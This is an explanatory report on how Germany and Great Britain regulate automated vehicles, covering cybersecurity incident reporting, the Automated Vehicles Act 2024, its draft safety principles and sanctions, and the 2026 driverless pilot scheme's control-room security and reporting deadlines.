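According to Automotive IQ's *Article 2(2)(c) Exempts Your Vehicle From the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the exemption does not cover equipment that the transport company adds later. *Exclusions And Transitional Scope Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Gauci, 2025) likewise distinguishes systems delivered as part of an approved vehicle from the same systems sold separately. A tracking box fitted to the shuttles after purchase would probably fall under the Act.

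Since 11 September 2026 the maker of the tracking box has had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Regulation 155 sets no equally precise deadline for the maker of an ordinary car with a flaw in its steering. The BSI Act may partly fill this gap if the flaw leads to a serious incident at the company itself.

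### An intruder on the shuttle's link

Suppose an outsider gains access to the radio link of a shuttle on its way to the hospital and commands it to pull into the oncoming lane.

The shuttle must detect unauthorised access and bring itself to a safe stop. If it fails to recognise the intruder, for example because they used stolen but valid login details, it must still check any manoeuvre it is told to make and refuse it if it is dangerous. A command that looks harmless, such as one to wait at the kerb, could get through.

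The next safeguard is the technical supervisor, to whom the shuttle must report any impairment. The supervisor then has the usual duties after a safe stop, including contacting the passengers. If this contact runs over the compromised link, the supervisor needs another channel, such as a phone. A shuttle without ordinary controls can leave the safe stop only if the supervisor initiates it, so the intruder must not be able to pose as the supervisor. The AFGBV requires the manual to set out who may do what, but it does not require the personal key that remote drivers need.

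The manufacturer, which must monitor its vehicles for attacks under Regulation 155, must report the access as soon as it detects it. Section 1f does not require the transport company to do the same, even though the company's control room may notice the access first. However, the company must immediately tell the area authority if it can no longer guarantee that the supervisor can deactivate the shuttles. If the problem persists, the authority must revoke the area approval.

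| Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | KBA and area authority | Immediately after detecting the access |
| Transport company | Area authority | Immediately, if it can no longer guarantee remote deactivation |
| Either company, if the BSI Act covers it and the incident is serious | BSI | Early warning within 24 hours |

The other seven shuttles run the same software, but the Act does not expressly require anyone to stop them. The manufacturer may have to stop them as a "necessary measure". The KBA can also suspend the operating permit while it investigates, which would take all eight off the road.

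The manufacturer then writes a patch. If the shuttles have a national permit, the KBA must approve the patch first, because the rule on changes has no exception for urgent security fixes. Unless the KBA acts quickly, the company must either run the shuttles with a known security flaw or leave them in the depot.

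## Great Britain: the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Unlike German law, the British Act makes one company responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives. It leaves much of the detail to regulations that ministers have yet to write. As of December 2026, nobody can obtain an authorisation under it.

The Act resulted from a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that propose law reforms. The commissions held three rounds of consultation between 2018 and 2020 and published 75 recommendations in January 2022, according to the Department for Transport's notes on the Act.

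### Two decisions before a car may drive itself

To sell a car in Great Britain that drives itself on motorways, a carmaker first needs type approval, because owners cannot otherwise register the car. It must also obtain authorisation. Until it does, buyers remain the drivers and must watch the road, however well the software drives. The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle both decisions.

Authorisation depends on the self-driving test in section 1 of the Act. A vehicle passes if its designers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if the feature can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The definition does not mention where such a person sits, so a taxi that relies on an employee in a control room to watch the cameras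 and brake in an emergency would seem to fail the test, just like a car with a safety driver.

A vehicle passes or fails the self-driving test for particular locations and circumstances, so a car might pass on dry motorways but fail in a town centre. If the car can also park itself, that is a separate feature. For each feature, the authorisation must state whether it needs a person in the car, how people switch it on and off, and where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes the test. One authorisation can cover a single vehicle or a whole model. It takes effect when it appears in a public register, which also names the responsible company.

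In Britain, the national authorisation will set where driverless vehicles may run, whereas a German operator needs a separate decision on this from a state authority.

Ministers can also set requirements for vehicles, for example on recognising an overloaded boot or protecting against cyberattacks. In its December 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked what evidence applicants should submit and whether they could reuse evidence from type approval. Many companies would like to reuse it. In an earlier exercise, summarised in the department's *Automated vehicles* (2026), several respondents asked the government not to add any requirements to those of the UN ADS regulation. Their request is reasonable for the safety case, since a second one would mostly repeat the first. But the examiner also has to decide whether the saloon can obey British traffic law on British motorways,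 and a safety case written for the world market may contain little evidence of that.

### The company, the user and the operator

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. For the saloon, this entity would probably be the carmaker.

The entity must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent. Bus and lorry operators already have to meet the repute condition, and an unspent conviction for a serious offence would normally rule a company out. The company needs enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator and pay any penalties. The department suggests that a bank balance, an overdraft facility or insurance could serve as proof. To show competence, the company might submit a safety management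 system that sets out who is responsible for what. It must also appoint a manager to supply the information that regulators need.

The financial condition partly solves the problem of the bankrupt manufacturer, which UN Regulation 155 does not solve. An overdraft agreed in 2028 may not pay for a security patch in 2045. If the company fails, the government can withdraw the authorisation. The saloon's owner could then still drive it by hand, but a van without a driver's seat would be almost worthless to its owner.

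The person in the saloon is its user-in-charge while the motorway feature is on. The Act defines a user-in-charge as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. They must be awake, sober and in the driving seat, and must hold the right licence. They may watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which switches off when they have to take over, but may not use a mobile phone. The user-in-charge is not responsible for how the car drives and is immune from the related driving offences, whereas a commuter in a similar car in Germany remains the driver in law.

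The government has asked whether users-in-charge need special training and whether to lift any other bans on what drivers may do. Ministers can change these rules by regulation.

Suppose another company wants to run delivery vans in Leeds with nobody on board. The vans need an authorised self-driving entity too, but they also need a licensed no-user-in-charge operator, because nobody is in them to deal with a puncture or an insecure load. The operator has to know where the vans are, keep them maintained and insured, and detect and deal with problems during journeys. The Act's notes compare the role to a bus operator's. It carries the same three conditions of repute, finance and competence, and one company can hold both roles.

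If a van gets stuck, the operator might send a mechanic, advise the van remotely or, to a limited extent, drive it remotely. The department thinks that remote assistants should not make safety-critical decisions, and that the driving system should make the final decision. It also sees a use for slow remote driving to move a broken-down vehicle to the side of the road. It is less clear whether an operator should be allowed to drive a lorry remotely on every trip between a depot and the motorway, and the department asked for views on this.

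It also asked how many vehicles one assistant should support, what training assistants need and what hours they should work. German law requires the technical supervisor to be qualified as an engineer or technician. In Britain the licensed operator can be a company, so the rules could focus on the organisation as a whole. The operator may hire another firm to run the control room but remains legally responsible.

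### Handing back control

When the saloon approaches the end of the motorway, it must signal to the user-in-charge to take over. The Act calls this signal a transition demand, and under section 7 ministers must set requirements for it.

As far as reasonably practicable, anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge must be able to notice the demand, and ministers must pay particular regard to disabled people. A deaf user might not hear a chime, for example, so the car might also flash a light or vibrate the seat. The car must then give the person enough time to prepare and take control, and must keep driving itself safely and legally until that time ends. It must then give a further signal. If the person still has not responded, the car must deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping.

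The Act does not fix the length of this period. UN Regulation 157 requires ten seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour covers more than 300 metres. The UN ADS regulation sets no minimum, and the manufacturer is expected to justify its choice in the safety case. The Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should set its own figure and whether that figure should vary with the situation.

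A fixed minimum period is easy to test. It is also fairer to users, who become responsible for the driving again when the period ends, even if they have not touched the wheel. But ten seconds may be more than someone listening to the radio needs and too short for someone absorbed in a film. A minimum with a duty to allow more time where necessary would cover both cases.

### The ten draft principles

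Section 2 of the Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. They must have particular regard to it when they apply the self-driving test, and must report each year on how the authorised fleet performs against it. No vehicle can be authorised until the statement takes effect.

On 17 June 2026 the government published a draft for consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under it, self-driving vehicles should:

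1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control at all times, including in unexpected events
3. anticipate hazards and respond to them early
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
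8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within their design limits
10. take account of the territory they drive in

Most of these are qualities a driving instructor would look for, but the last has more demanding details. If a company compares its vehicles with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so it could not simply show that its taxis crash less often than the average motorist in an American city.

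The sixth principle comes from a proposed principle on equality and fairness, which 85% of those who answered the question supported. Respondents worried that cameras and software might be worse at recognising wheelchair users, children or people with darker skin. An improvement in the average could hide this, because total deaths could still fall if the vehicles halved deaths among car passengers but hit more wheelchair users.

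The principles contain no thresholds, so an examiner has to decide, for example, how much room is enough when a van overtakes a cyclist. To help, the Vehicle Certification Agency and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, have adapted the framework used by driving examiners into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. They developed the competencies for the pilot scheme, and the department expects them to support authorisation later.

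The government left out cyber resilience, which it prefers to regulate elsewhere, and explainability, the ability to find out why a vehicle acted as it did. Of 61 respondents, 61% agreed with its approach to the excluded principles and 26% did not. Some who disagreed argued that people will not trust a vehicle whose behaviour nobody can explain. Leaving out explainability could also make the regulator's job harder with end-to-end AI systems.

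### How good a driver must the software be?

The Act requires ministers to frame the principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. Because the Act says "equivalent to, or higher than", ministers can choose a stricter benchmark, and people have argued for years about whether they should.

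The Law Commissions had consulted on three options for how safe automated vehicles should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The average driver is the easiest standard to measure and to beat. Never causing a crash through one's own fault is the most demanding, because even careful people make mistakes. The competent and careful driver falls somewhere in between, but crash statistics do not identify careful drivers.

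All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions therefore recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport set the standard.

In 2022 the government proposed the competent and careful driver as the safety standard for self-driving vehicles. In the consultation reported in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), 56% of respondents supported the proposal and 39% opposed it. Several opponents wanted a stricter standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one or that it would reduce collisions.

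The case for a higher standard came up again in the 2025 call for evidence, which drew 80 responses. Some respondents said that matching careful humans amounts to accepting the present number of deaths. They also thought this standard unambitious for machines that do not get tired and may detect more than a person can. The public might forgive a human error more readily than the same error by a computer. The consultancy DG Cities found that setting the safety standard above the level of careful human drivers could significantly increase public support, although safety was not a priority for many people in its survey.

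Other respondents warned of longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market. If that delayed the vehicles' introduction, it would also delay any reduction in road deaths. One respondent feared that very cautious vehicles would provoke other drivers into aggressive manoeuvres.

The department also commissioned six public workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent driver" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average. Many found the phrase ambiguous. One suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others liked the idea.

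The draft keeps to the minimum standard the Act allows. The government gave three main reasons. First, nobody has defined a higher standard, and much of what respondents suggested for one also appeared in their descriptions of a careful driver. Second, the UN ADS regulation uses the careful driver as its standard, so a stricter British rule would impose extra requirements. Third, those requirements would slow down authorisation.

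The lack of a definition is a weak argument, because the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. To show that automated vehicles can improve safety, the department cites research by Waymo, whose cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The same figures suggest that at least one company could meet a stricter standard.

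They do not settle the matter, because they come from a single company in the United States and compare its cars with ordinary drivers rather than careful ones. The argument from the UN rules is stronger, because a manufacturer that has to prove one level of safety in Germany and another in Britain may launch in Germany first.

Because there is no definition of a careful driver, the government judges the vehicles by their behaviour. An examiner would, for example, mark down an automated taxi that did not slow down near parked vans. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar approach for motorway systems. It describes a careful driver as someone good enough to be admitted to the training programme for driving examiners, which is much more concrete than the British standard.

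### Why there is no numerical target

The government has for now rejected suggestions of a target such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials and pilots will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Local comparisons are unreliable because crash rates differ between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

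These reasons are convincing for authorisation, since even a large test fleet would need decades to confirm the EU's indicative death rate, but they are less convincing for the years afterwards. The Act's second aim is safer roads, and ministers cannot report on that every year without comparing crash figures. Some respondents proposed examining design and testing before launch, and comparing vehicles with human drivers later, when there is enough data. A numerical threshold at that stage could trigger a review of a model's authorisation, but the draft does not include one.

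### When the software changes

A year after launch, the saloon's maker wants the car's motorway feature to work on other main roads. The authorisation names the locations where the car passes the test, so the Vehicle Certification Agency would have to vary the authorisation. The Act lets ministers make regulations on the procedure for doing so.

If the carmaker rewrites the saloon's lane-changing software for use on the same motorways, it must ensure that the car still passes the self-driving test, but the Act does not settle whether it needs permission before sending out the update. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked how to manage such changes and when to require a new authorisation.

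UN Regulation 156 leaves the first assessment of an update to the manufacturer, while a German national permit requires advance approval of every change. Respondents to the call for evidence on the safety principles suggested a middle course, with reauthorisation only after major changes. However, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, because retraining an AI model can change how the car behaves at every junction without altering any of the surrounding code.

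It would be better to check whether the evidence behind the authorisation still applies to the updated car. If the old lane-change tests no longer apply, the company would have to repeat them and show the agency the results. Any rule should include an exception for security fixes.

### Inspections and sanctions

The department expects the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency to share in-use regulation. They will check that companies meet their conditions and investigate incidents.

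The Act also closes the legal gap that arises when a driverless taxi runs a red light. If a self-driving vehicle does something that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a human were in control, it commits a "traffic infraction", and the regulator can act against the authorised self-driving entity. The regulator may learn of the infraction from the company's own reports, the police, a camera or a member of the public. It can demand information, summon staff to an interview and, with a warrant, search the company's premises.

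The department wants to begin with advice and warnings. If these do not work, or the case is too serious, the regulator can use formal sanctions:

| Sanction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Compliance notice | The company must take specified steps to meet its obligations or prevent a similar infraction |
| Redress notice | The company must repair or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance |
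| Monetary penalty | The company must pay a sum, which can grow daily if the failure continues |
| Variation, suspension or withdrawal of the authorisation | The vehicle may drive itself only under new conditions, or not at all |

The regulator can suspend an authorisation while it is investigating, but it cannot fine the authorised self-driving entity for an infraction that appears to be wholly the operator's fault. If a van runs a red light because its operator broke a licence condition on maintenance, the penalty would go to the operator.

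The government still has to set the maximum penalty. It has considered a share of turnover, as in the Gas Act (10%), a fixed sum, as in the Wireless Telegraphy Act (£2 million), and the higher of the two, as in the Data Protection Act (£17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover). It asked whether a fixed limit should be below £10 million, above £25 million or in between. The higher of a fixed sum and a share of turnover looks best for this industry, because a £10 million fine would be trivial for Alphabet, while a young software company may have almost no turnover.

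A company commits an offence under the Act if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it has to provide. The offence is more serious if accurate and complete information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind then killed or seriously injured someone. Managers can go to prison in some cases. The Law Commissions had found that the law on corporate manslaughter, fraud, and health and safety did not fully cover such conduct. These offences matter more than they would for ordinary cars, because so much of the evidence about a driving system comes from the company that sells it.

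### Inspectors who do not assign blame

The Act also provides for independent inspectors who will investigate incidents solely to prevent new ones. Britain already has similar bodies for air, marine and rail accidents. The inspectors will publish reports and make non-binding recommendations.

Inspectors appointed under the Act can investigate an incident on a road in Great Britain if an authorised automated vehicle was there and the incident caused damage or could have done so. The vehicle does not have to be at fault, and near misses count. Because an authorised vehicle must have been present, crashes involving only pilot vehicles without an authorisation seem to fall outside the inspectors' remit. That would be a pity, as they may learn the most from the first crashes.

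The inspectors can demand evidence, enter premises and direct traffic at the scene. The regulator will not be able to obtain the evidence they collect. An engineer may speak more openly about a mistake if the conversation cannot lead to a fine. This separation also means that two teams may examine the same wrecked vehicle, although the department wants the inspectors to avoid asking for data that another authority already holds.

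The Secretary of State appoints the inspectors, who may have to criticise the department's own rules. The existing accident branches also sit within the department. The call for evidence asked whether somebody should review how the new inspectors use their powers.

### Who may call a car self-driving

A driver who believes that an assistance system can drive the car may stop watching the road. From 7 January 2027, businesses may therefore use certain words to promote or supply a vehicle to users in Great Britain only if the vehicle is authorised or officially listed as self-driving. The draft of the Department for Transport's *The Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* lists eight terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The offence in section 78 had no effect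 until ministers specified the words, as Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self-driving vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains.

The name of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" contains one of these terms, so on the face of it Tesla could not use that name to sell the system to British drivers, even with the word "supervised" in it.

The same rule covers equipment, such as a driving kit that a garage fits to an older car. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the rule applies only if the seller is acting in the course of business and directs the term at people who use or might use a vehicle. It must also be reasonable to expect that such people in Great Britain will see the term. A chip maker could therefore still offer an "autonomous driving" processor to carmakers in a trade brochure. A separate offence covers marketing that could confuse drivers about whether they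 need to pay attention, which might include a video of someone asleep at the wheel.

Respondents to the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2025) strongly supported protecting the terms. The department also had a commercial reason to protect them, because it thinks exaggerated claims undermine trust in assistance systems as well as in self-driving vehicles, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

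The marketing rules will apply before anyone can obtain an authorisation. Carmakers will therefore be allowed to advertise hardly any vehicles in Great Britain as self-driving for most of 2027.

### What applies in December 2026

| Part of the framework | Status |
|---|---|
| Updated vehicle-tampering offence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Further provisions under a second commencement order | In force since 15 May 2026 |
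| Permits for automated passenger services | In use for the pilot scheme |
| Marketing restrictions | Made, apply from 7 January 2027 |
| Statement of safety principles | Draft, consultation closed on 9 September 2026, due before Parliament in 2027 |
| Authorisation, operator licensing, in-use regulation and inspectors | Call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026, regulations still to come, due in the second half of 2027 |

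Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State issued Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations* (2026) records the second commencement order. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the closing date for the consultation on the safety principles.

The government does not appear to have responded yet to the consultation on the principles or the call for evidence on the wider framework. ITS UK, an industry association for transport technology, backed the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

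The timetable is tight. Roads minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the statement of safety principles would come before it in 2027, subject to the results of the consultation (Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). Parliament must approve the statement before the first authorisation. The government has also promised another consultation on the details of the authorisation process, and must then write the regulations. If any of these steps is delayed by a few months, the carmaker seeking authorisation for its motorway saloon will have to wait until 2028.

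## Great Britain: the 2026 pilot scheme and its security requirements

Since spring 2026, companies that want to carry passengers in Great Britain without a driver have been able to apply to a pilot scheme instead of waiting for authorisation under the 2024 Act. The scheme combines older vehicle law with the Act's permits for passenger services. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) sets out what applicants have to show.

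The scheme is only for vehicles that need no safety driver (a person who watches the drive and can take over at once). A company that keeps a safety driver is running a trial and needs no special permit. It only has to obey ordinary traffic law and should follow a non-binding code of practice, as Connick (2026) told the London Assembly on behalf of the transport department in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*.

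A company that wants to run twenty driverless taxis in London might buy electric cars from a carmaker, have a software firm fit them with sensors and a driving system, and run a control room whose staff help cars that get stuck. Before it applies, the company has to discuss its plans at length with the Vehicle Certification Agency, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) and the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles.

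### Approval, special order and listing

Like any other car, the taxis must be registered, which requires an approval certificate. The company can use a type approval or individual vehicle approval, in which an inspector examines each car separately. Neither route currently suits a vehicle without a driver's seat or manual controls, because the government has not yet adapted the approval rules to such designs. The company therefore has to buy cars with a steering wheel.

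The company next needs a vehicle special order, an exemption under section 44 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 for vehicles that cannot comply with the ordinary rules on construction and use. A driverless taxi is bound to break regulation 107 of the 1986 construction and use regulations, which restricts leaving a motor vehicle unattended and was written for drivers who walk away from a running car. The department has attached nearly the whole safety assessment to the exemption from this one rule, so the special order is the hardest step.

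An order lists each vehicle by its identification or registration number, so a company that adds a taxi must get that car covered too. The Secretary of State for Transport can refuse an order even if the applicant has good evidence, and can revoke one if the company breaks the order's conditions.

The third step is listing under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The Secretary of State lists a vehicle that can, at least in some circumstances, drive itself safely and lawfully without anyone controlling it or needing to monitor it. The listing depends on the special order, because a taxi without the exemption could not lawfully drive itself. The evidence for the order also supports the listing, so the company does not have to prove its case twice. Once the car is listed, its registration record can show that it is self-driving, and the 2018 Act's rules on insurers' liability apply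 to it.

Listing had little practical use before the pilots. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence*, no car approved for British roads in June 2025 had an automated lane keeping system, the motorway technology covered by UN Regulation 157.

### What the examiners check

According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), the assessment for the special order covers the driving system, cybersecurity and software updates, and the management of the operation.

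To assess the driving system, the examiners use the draft UN ADS regulation that was before the World Forum when the department wrote its guidance. They audit the company's processes, then assess its safety case, then run their own spot checks on the road, on a track and in simulation. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. An applicant may propose another assessment method if it explains why the usual one does not fit and why its own is equivalent.

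Staff in the control room may advise the driving system but may not drive the car. If a taxi stops behind a badly parked lorry, an assistant can suggest a way past, and the system decides whether to take it. The company must show that the connection is good enough, with evidence on delay, bandwidth and coverage, and must have a fallback for when it fails. The department gives no figures for any of these.

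The examiners also visit the operator before the service starts to check whether staff follow the written procedures. They look at maintenance, insurance and the incident management plan, among other things. The plan has to include instructions for firefighters on how to stop a taxi from moving off, how to get into it and where to find its electrical parts.

If the software firm later rewrites part of the driving system, the company may have to notify the Vehicle Certification Agency beforehand. The special order defines which changes require notification. The guidance refers to notification rather than permission, so an urgent security patch could go out faster than in Germany, where the national permit requires the authority's prior approval.

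### The passenger permit and local consent

With the order and the listing, the company could run driverless delivery cars. To carry passengers, it should also obtain an automated passenger services permit under Part 5 of the 2024 Act. The permit exempts the service from the taxi, private hire or bus legislation that would otherwise apply, including the requirement for a licensed driver.

The regulations behind the permits took effect on 15 May 2026. Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, had called them a key step in implementing the Act when he laid them before Parliament in April. They do not prescribe how to make or decide an application, and the department covers this in non-statutory guidance instead. The department can therefore correct the procedure after the first few cases without going back to Parliament, so the requirements may change while an applicant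 is preparing its file. A scrutiny committee drew the regulations to the special attention of the House, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026).

The DVSA grants the permits for taxi-like services in England and bus-like services throughout Great Britain. A company applying to run a taxi-like service must show good repute, enough money and competent management. It must also explain how passengers can get help, what happens if someone attacks or harasses them, and how wheelchair users get in and out, including in an emergency. The government charges no fee yet but intends to introduce one.

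The DVSA cannot grant the permit without the consent of each taxi and private hire licensing authority in whose area the service may run, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the Department for Transport's guidance for local bodies. In London, the licensing authority is Transport for London (TfL). If the taxis also went to Watford, just outside the capital, the company would also need consent from the licensing authority there. Bus-like services need consent only where a public body franchises the buses, which in March 2026 meant London and Greater Manchester. The DVSA must also consult the police, and it consults other emergency services and the road authorities that the service would substantially affect. None of these bodies can veto the permit, but their objections can lead to conditions, delay or refusal.

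TfL had published neither its criteria nor a date for releasing them by October 2026, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The transport committee of the Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, wants TfL to require clear plans for data sharing, accessibility, passenger safety and dealings with the emergency services. The committee found that the vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible. It also doubted that safety figures from American cities would apply in London, and Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport director, questioned the figures themselves when he spoke to the committee.

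The committee believes that the power to grant permits should pass to TfL, which already licenses taxis and private hire cars. Connick defended the present division in June and saw no plans to change it. The Law Commissions had recommended a national system because the old licence categories fit driverless vehicles badly and because safety assessment needs consistency and expertise. The case for a national system is strong for the driving system, which does not need a separate examination in every town, but weaker for the number of taxis, because congestion is local. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee also wants TfL to be able to set fleet limits under the rules planned for 2027.

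A permit can last up to five years, but pilots will get about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). The holder must apply for renewal two to six months before the permit expires. With a 12-month permit, the taxi company would have to apply between the sixth and the tenth month, with as little as six months of service to support its application.

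### Securing the car

The London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026) raises the possibility of terrorist attacks that cause chaos across the transport network, and of attackers who disable a vehicle until someone pays a ransom. To guard against such attacks, the pilot scheme sets some requirements for the vehicle and others for its operator.

The examiners use UN Regulations 155 and 156 as the benchmark for the vehicle. They check its protection against attack, the security of its updates, and whether the applicant has adequate processes for both. Without the special order, a small driverless pilot fleet might avoid both regulations, because Great Britain exempts small series and individually approved vehicles from them. If the taxis are a volume model whose maker already holds both approvals for other markets, the maker can add those approvals to its British type approval,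 according to the Vehicle Certification Agency.

However, the carmaker's approval for the original car may not be enough, because the software firm has since added a driving system, new sensors and a permanent link to a control room. The department asks for protection of the driving system and any system that interacts with it, and the examiners look for ways remote services could endanger the cars.

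### Securing the control room

Regulation 155 covers the approval of vehicles and their manufacturers. It "does not extend to the operating centre", according to the Department for Transport's call for evidence of December 2025. Someone who broke into the taxi company's control room could send instructions to twenty cars through a trusted link, even if the carmaker had met every requirement of Regulation 155. If the cars had a remote driving function, the intruder might also be able to steer them.

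The pilot scheme closes this gap by requiring the operator to assess itself against the Cyber Assessment Framework of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, and to submit the evidence. The agency designed it for organisations that run essential services, such as energy and water companies. The framework has four objectives: managing security risks, protecting systems against attack, detecting attacks, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. Each objective is divided into outcomes, and organisations can largely choose the technology they use to achieve them.

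One group of outcomes concerns who can log in and which functions they can use. The taxi company might show that its assistants log in with a physical key as well as a password, that each can use only the functions the job requires, and that those who resign promptly lose access. The examiners may also ask for a diagram of how data travels between the cars and the control room.

The guidance does not specify which outcomes an operator must achieve in full. Operators of riskier services are expected to provide more detailed evidence, and the risk depends partly on the number of vehicles and the operator's degree of control over them. This is sensible for a scheme that might include both a single shuttle and a large taxi fleet. However, two similar companies could face different demands, and the starting point is still each company's own view of its weaknesses.

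The company has to assess the risk of every staff role in its control rooms, depots and customer support centres. An assistant who can suggest a path to a car, override a security system or set destinations for the whole fleet could do great harm if bribed or blackmailed. A call handler who can only see the cabin cameras poses mostly a privacy risk. The DVSA looks at training, working hours, rules on working from home and measures against drug and alcohol misuse.

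The department wants companies to consider criminal record checks for operational staff, and may impose stricter requirements on remote operators who have a lot of influence over how the cars behave. If a person's health affects safety, a doctor registered in the UK should assess it. The company only has to confirm that the assessment took place.

The department's list also covers the building, including electronic logs of who enters secure areas, alarms for when the centre is empty, and CCTV sharp enough to identify a person. Cleaners and visitors should have an escort. The company should plan for a power cut, fire or flood, and consider whether it needs a backup data centre. Most of these are points to consider, not fixed rules, but the DVSA can ask the company to justify any it leaves out.

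If different companies hold the special order and the passenger permit, the department expects the permit holder to meet the operator's cybersecurity requirements too. The permit holder must also think about the booking app and the passenger information screens, because they hold personal data or connect to the car.

### What the company must report, and when

The special order and the permit each come with reporting duties.

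| Event | First notice | Fuller report | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving-safety event, such as a collision | 24 hours | 30 days | Special order |
| Cyberattack on a vehicle, or a vulnerability in it | 72 hours | 30 days | Special order |
| Cyberattack that affects the operator | 72 hours | 30 days | Special order |
| Critical incident in the passenger service, such as an injury, a fire or a safeguarding problem | 24 hours | On request | Permit |
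| Other incident, such as a parking fine or outside disruption | Without unreasonable delay | On request | Permit |

The deadlines run from the moment the company learns of the event. The special order will specify which driving events must be reported and set dates for regular reports on driving safety and vehicle cybersecurity. The company must report cyber incidents without unreasonable delay, and within 72 hours at most. If it does not yet know what happened, it should report what it knows in good faith and add the missing details later.

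The taxi company's security team discovers at nine on a Monday morning that somebody has logged in to the control room with an assistant's stolen password. The company must notify the authorities by nine on Thursday morning. At noon on Monday, it learns that the intruder sent a taxi a false suggestion and that the car pulled out in front of a bus, which just managed to stop. This is a dangerous occurrence because it could have led to a collision, so the permit requires the company to report it by noon on Tuesday. If the intruder also copied passengers' names and journeys, data protection law may require the company to notify the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours.

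For vehicles, the department counts a vulnerability as an incident even if nobody has exploited it. A researcher's email about a flaw in the taxi's modem could therefore trigger the 72-hour deadline. Regulation 155 sets no such deadline, and the German duty to report immediately covers only actual manipulation. The operator's own duty is narrower than the duty for vehicles, because it applies only to a suspected or confirmed attack. It does not clearly cover a vulnerability in the control room that nobody seems to have exploited.

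The carmaker or the software firm may also hear of a flaw weeks before the taxi company does. The deadline in the guidance runs from "knowledge of the incident", but it is unclear whose knowledge counts, so the taxi company would be wise to require its suppliers by contract to report flaws within a day.

These duties bind a company through the conditions attached to its order or permit. A company that ignores them can lose that order or permit, and a poor record can count against its good repute in later applications.

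### Who should carry the duties after the pilots

The pilot requirements are temporary. The full Act is planned to apply from late 2027. Driverless services will then need a licensed operator, and the government has to decide which security duties to put into the licence. The Department for Transport asked about this in the call for evidence that closed in March 2026.

One question was how to manage relations between vehicle makers, suppliers of driving systems and operators. Under type approval, when several companies build a vehicle in stages, each must consider cybersecurity at its own stage. The department doubts whether this shared responsibility can work for automated vehicles, which need constant security attention after they leave the factory. In the London example, the carmaker knows the brakes and steering, the software firm writes the updates, and the taxi company sees the control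 room logs. If an attacker enters through the control room and reaches the brakes, none of the three can see the whole attack.

It also asked:

- whether Regulations 155 and 156 miss anything specific to automated vehicles
- which security matters to examine before licensing an operator, from the car's controls, sensors and data links to the workstations, the building and the staff
- what an operator needs in order to detect and respond to attacks
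- how and when companies should report cyber incidents, and what the reports should contain

The department has in effect tried out answers to most of these questions in the pilot scheme. On the first, about dividing duties, it has only made each holder of an order or permit responsible for its own contractors. A single company answerable for the security of the whole chain would be easier to regulate but, like the manufacturer in Germany, might have to vouch for a control room that someone else runs.

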